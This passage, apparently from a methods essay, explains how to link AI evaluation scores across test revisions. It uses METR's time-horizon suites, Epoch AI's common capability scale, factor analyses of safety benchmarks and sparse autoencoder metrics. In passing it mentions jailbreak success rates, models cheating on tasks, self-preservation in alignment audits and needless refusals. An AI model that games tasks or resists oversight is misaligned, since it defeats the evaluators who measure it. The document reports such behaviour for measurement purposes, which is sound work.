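| TruthfulQA | Since 2021, but comparable only within one version | Several scores under one name, with a revision in 2025 | Depends on the version | Moderate, mixed with factual knowledge | Usable only if someone re-scores old models on one version |
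| BBQ | Since 2021, with many reported values | Fixed questions, but two scores that can diverge | Almost none in the bias score of recent Claude models | Narrow, and mixed with reasoning and caution | A check for regressions, not a trend |
| Performance gap recovered | Since 2023, with few comparable values | Fixed formula, changing models and tasks | Large on harder tasks | Close, though through a substitute for human supervision | Promising if researchers fix the tasks and models |
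| Jailbreak success rate | Since about 2023, comparable within individual tests | Changes with the attack, number of attempts and judge | Large against persistent attackers | Direct for misuse, weak for a model's own goals | No single series without re-running new attacks on old models |

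## Joining an old metric to a new one

Many safety measures would have a longer record if researchers could run old models on the current version of each test. This is the best way to repair a break in the record because it replaces the old values with new measurements. Where it isn't possible, researchers can score a few items on both versions and use the ratio to convert the rest. If too few items have both scores, a statistical model can sometimes put many overlapping tests on one scale. Each successive method needs less new testing but relies on more assumptions.

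### Re-scoring

If only the judge or the calculation changed, researchers can re-score an old model from its stored outputs. If the tasks changed, they have to run the old model on the new tasks, as they did when they tested old classifiers against AutoAttack and earlier Claude models on each new version of Anthropic's audit.

Researchers should settle the new metric before they score the old items on it, or they may adjust it until the old scores look right. They should also choose the old items by a rule, such as every model that held the record, and report any that they could not run. If an old item needs different software, running at least one other item on both will show how much the software affects the scores.

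### METR's move to a new set of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has kept a capability measure going through two revisions. It estimates how long software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks take skilled people, mostly by timing them, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is 50%, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

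METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced the first revision in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 102 as they were. It generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It also replaced Vivaria, the software that ran the tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework.

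METR re-scored 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also left out models that were far behind the best when they came out, since they would hardly affect the trend. It ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn, but only with the old software.

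To separate the two changes, METR ran three models with every combination of old and new tasks and software. When the software changed, o3's horizon fell 17% on the old tasks, from 94 minutes to 78, but barely moved on the new tasks, from 116 to 119. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

### Link factors

For Claude Opus 4.5, the link factor (new score divided by old) is 320/289, or about 1.11. The table lists the factors for all seven models, oldest to newest, that have both scores in METR's comparison.

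| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Link factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The largest factor is almost four times the smallest, so there is no reliable way to convert the scores of models that METR did not re-score, as there would have been if all the factors were close to 1.11. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old suite and has no new value in the comparison. It was released between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but GPT-5's factor would convert its score to 189 minutes and Opus 4.5's to 135. An average would also be misleading, because the geometric mean of the seven factors is 0.96, which makes the two suites look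 almost interchangeable.

Some of this variation may be noise, since the error ranges are wide: the new one for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. But the estimates for both older models fell and those for all five recent ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used slightly different sets of models. A single link factor could not have revealed this, because multiplying every value by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

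To cover the whole period since 2019, METR combined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new values for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. Keeping the old values amounts to giving the three early models a link factor of 1, while the two versions of GPT-4 had factors of 0.65 and 0.42. Applying similar factors to the early models would lower their values and make growth look faster. A factor of 1 may still be about right, because METR added no tasks from the collection of very short ones, and the earliest models' scores probably depend most on those. Checking this would require running those models again.

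### The correction of March 2026

The second revision, on 3 March 2026, changed only the calculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve lengthens the horizon. If a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, the formula for p gives h = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours when β is 1 and 9.3 hours when β is 0.9. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less.

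METR could recalculate the horizons from its saved results without rerunning any models. Both values for Opus 4.5 in the table come from before the correction, so their ratio is a fair comparison. But if the correction lowered the newer value by 10%, to 288 minutes, a reader who compared it with the old, uncorrected 289 would wrongly conclude that the new tasks had made no difference.

METR publishes new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which shows both versions of the series, a dated list of changes, and links to the code and raw data. Readers can still confuse the two versions, because the page's FAQ lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old suite, while the new suite's value in January was 3 hours 34 minutes.

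METR will soon need another join, because its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as nearly saturated and METR now calls values above 16 hours unreliable. Near that limit, a few tasks or a small change in the fitted curve can greatly change the estimate. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7. In a separate check, METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, which lowered its horizon to 9 hours by making the curve steeper. A link to the next suite should therefore use several models well inside the range of both suites, not just the newest one.

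### Estimating a common scale

Sometimes no model has taken both the first test in a record and the last, but many models have taken some of the tests in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such overlaps to put AI models and capability benchmarks on one scale. The work came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. Its formula is:

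score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A computer finds the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose older models have taken only test A and newer ones only test B, and every model scores 50%. The older models' capability then equals A's difficulty and the newer models' equals B's, but the data don't show how far apart the two difficulties are, because no model has taken both tests. Suppose one model then takes both and scores 80% on A and 20% on B. If α is 1 for both tests, its capability is 1.39 units above A's difficulty and 1.39 below B's. B is therefore 2.77 units harder than A, and the newer models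 are 2.77 units more capable than the older ones.

The estimated gap depends entirely on that one model. If the model had seen A's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50% on A, the true gap would be half as large. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the calculation on random selections of the benchmarks, 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend does not depend on any one benchmark.

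They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's capability. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The scale also tends to exaggerate the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models have done well, because scores near zero give little information about how hard a test is.

Epoch AI uses the same formula in its Capabilities Index. Its *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses all the data together, so, as the *FAQ* warns, a model's value may shift when other models or benchmarks are added, even if its own scores haven't changed. A forecaster should therefore take the whole series from one dated edition rather than add the latest value to an older chart.

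### A common scale for safety tests

Capability benchmarks suit this method because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

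Safety tests seem to have less in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%. They were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless refusals, were at opposite ends of the strictness factor, so a stricter model tends to do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Anyone who combined these two tests into one safety scale would have to decide whether greater strictness counts as progress.

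Other studies disagree on whether one scale can cover different tests. Desai and colleagues found that separate traits for each benchmark predicted models' answers on safety tests better than a shared trait did, even when the benchmarks had the same label. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, did not find enough support for a common safety factor, though it compared only 18 models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) did find a general alignment factor across 24 models and 904 scenarios, with self-preservation as an exception. It tested 37 kinds of behaviour within one framework, so the shared format and scoring may account for part of the agreement. A common scale might work for scenarios from one such audit but fail for safety tests from different makers.

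Researchers could instead estimate a separate scale for each trait, but this takes more data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried this with four kinds of capability. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. In a safety scale, this assumption could create the trend that a forecaster is looking for.

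A safety scale would therefore require developers to run each new model on several older tests, and each new test on several older models, under fixed conditions. Researchers would also have to compare the scale with general capability, as Ren and colleagues did for single benchmarks, because tests that all mainly measure capability would fit a common scale well without showing any progress in safety.

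### When a join fails

| Obstacle | Why the join fails | What a forecaster can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No item has both scores, directly or through other tests | Run several items on both versions, if both still exist |
| A changed question | A ratio for one item says nothing about how another would score | Keep two series |
| Saturated scores | Two models with 99% on the old test may get 40% and 70% on the new one, which gives factors of 0.40 and 0.71 | Link through weaker models that neither test is too easy for |
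| Old models withdrawn | Nobody can give them the new tasks | Re-score saved transcripts, if only the scorer changed |
| An old metric that rewarded an artefact | Conversion carries the artefact into the new units | Drop the old values and re-score the old items |

### Reconstruction error and sparse probing

The overlap problem arises for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whenever researchers change language models. An SAE works on the activations of one layer of one model, so researchers cannot score an SAE for Pythia-70M on Gemma-2-2B. They can only retrain the old design on the new model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. That tests the design under new conditions but does not measure how good the original SAE was.

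Some conversions are exact within one model and layer. Anyone who knows the variance of the activations can turn a mean squared error into a normalised one. Loss recovered can also be converted between reference points, by rescaling the unrecovered part. In the earlier example, setting the activation to zero raised the loss by 8.0 and setting it to its mean raised it by 4.0, so the unrecovered part is twice as large with the mean as the reference. An SAE that recovers 90% by the zero reference therefore recovers 80% by the mean reference. This factor of two holds for every SAE at that place in the model on the same text, and one can calculate it without the old SAEs.

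Using the ratio of the scores themselves would give the wrong result. The first SAE in that example scored 97.5% and 95%, so the ratio is 0.974, which would convert the 90% to 87.7%.

No single factor can convert reconstruction error into a measure of whether latents match concepts. For the two autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues compared, the ratio of the absorption rate to the share of variance left unexplained is 1.75 for BatchTopK and 0.17 for Matryoshka. The two measures also rank the designs differently, since Matryoshka has the lower absorption rate but leaves more variance unexplained. A forecaster should end the reconstruction series where the metric changes and start a separate absorption series by measuring absorption in the old designs.

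Sparse probing is a better candidate for a join because its question has stayed the same, though its tasks and scoring have changed. In Chanin's audit, the conversion factor from SAEBench's version to sae-probes, with five latents, was 1.03 for a trained SAE and 1.00 for one with random weights. Two SAEs are too few to show how the factor changes with SAE quality. Re-scoring is safer than converting, and it is fairly easy for Gemma Scope because anyone can download its SAEs and the models they belong to. Outsiders can't redo the probing scores for the GPT-4 autoencoder because they have no access to GPT-4's activations.

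### What to save

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call for evaluations with locked versions and transparent reporting of sources. For later re-scoring, researchers would need to keep the following:

- **Weights.** Save the model or SAE under test. An SAE is useless without the exact language model, the layer and any scaling of the activations, so record those too. If a commercial model is about to be withdrawn, run any planned new test on it first, as METR did with o1-preview.
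- **Prompts and tasks.** Keep every version, including deleted tasks and the reason for each deletion. Private storage is better for tasks that could leak into training data.
- **Judge versions.** Record the exact model, its instructions and its settings. The judge may be withdrawn as well, so keep some transcripts that people have scored, against which researchers can check its replacement.
- **Seeds and individual results.** Store the score of every run on every task, with its random seed. An average is not enough to recalculate an error range or repair a mistake like the one METR found.
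- **Raw transcripts.** A new judge can score old behaviour from these, and reviewers can look for cheating that nobody knew about at the time. They can't show what the old model would have done in a new scenario.
- **Software and analysis code.** Save the tools the model could use, its time and token limits, and the code that turned results into the published number.
- **Scores from both versions.** Before retiring a metric, run it alongside its replacement on several items, from weak to strong. METR's table would have been much less informative with only the five recent models, because all of their factors were above 1.
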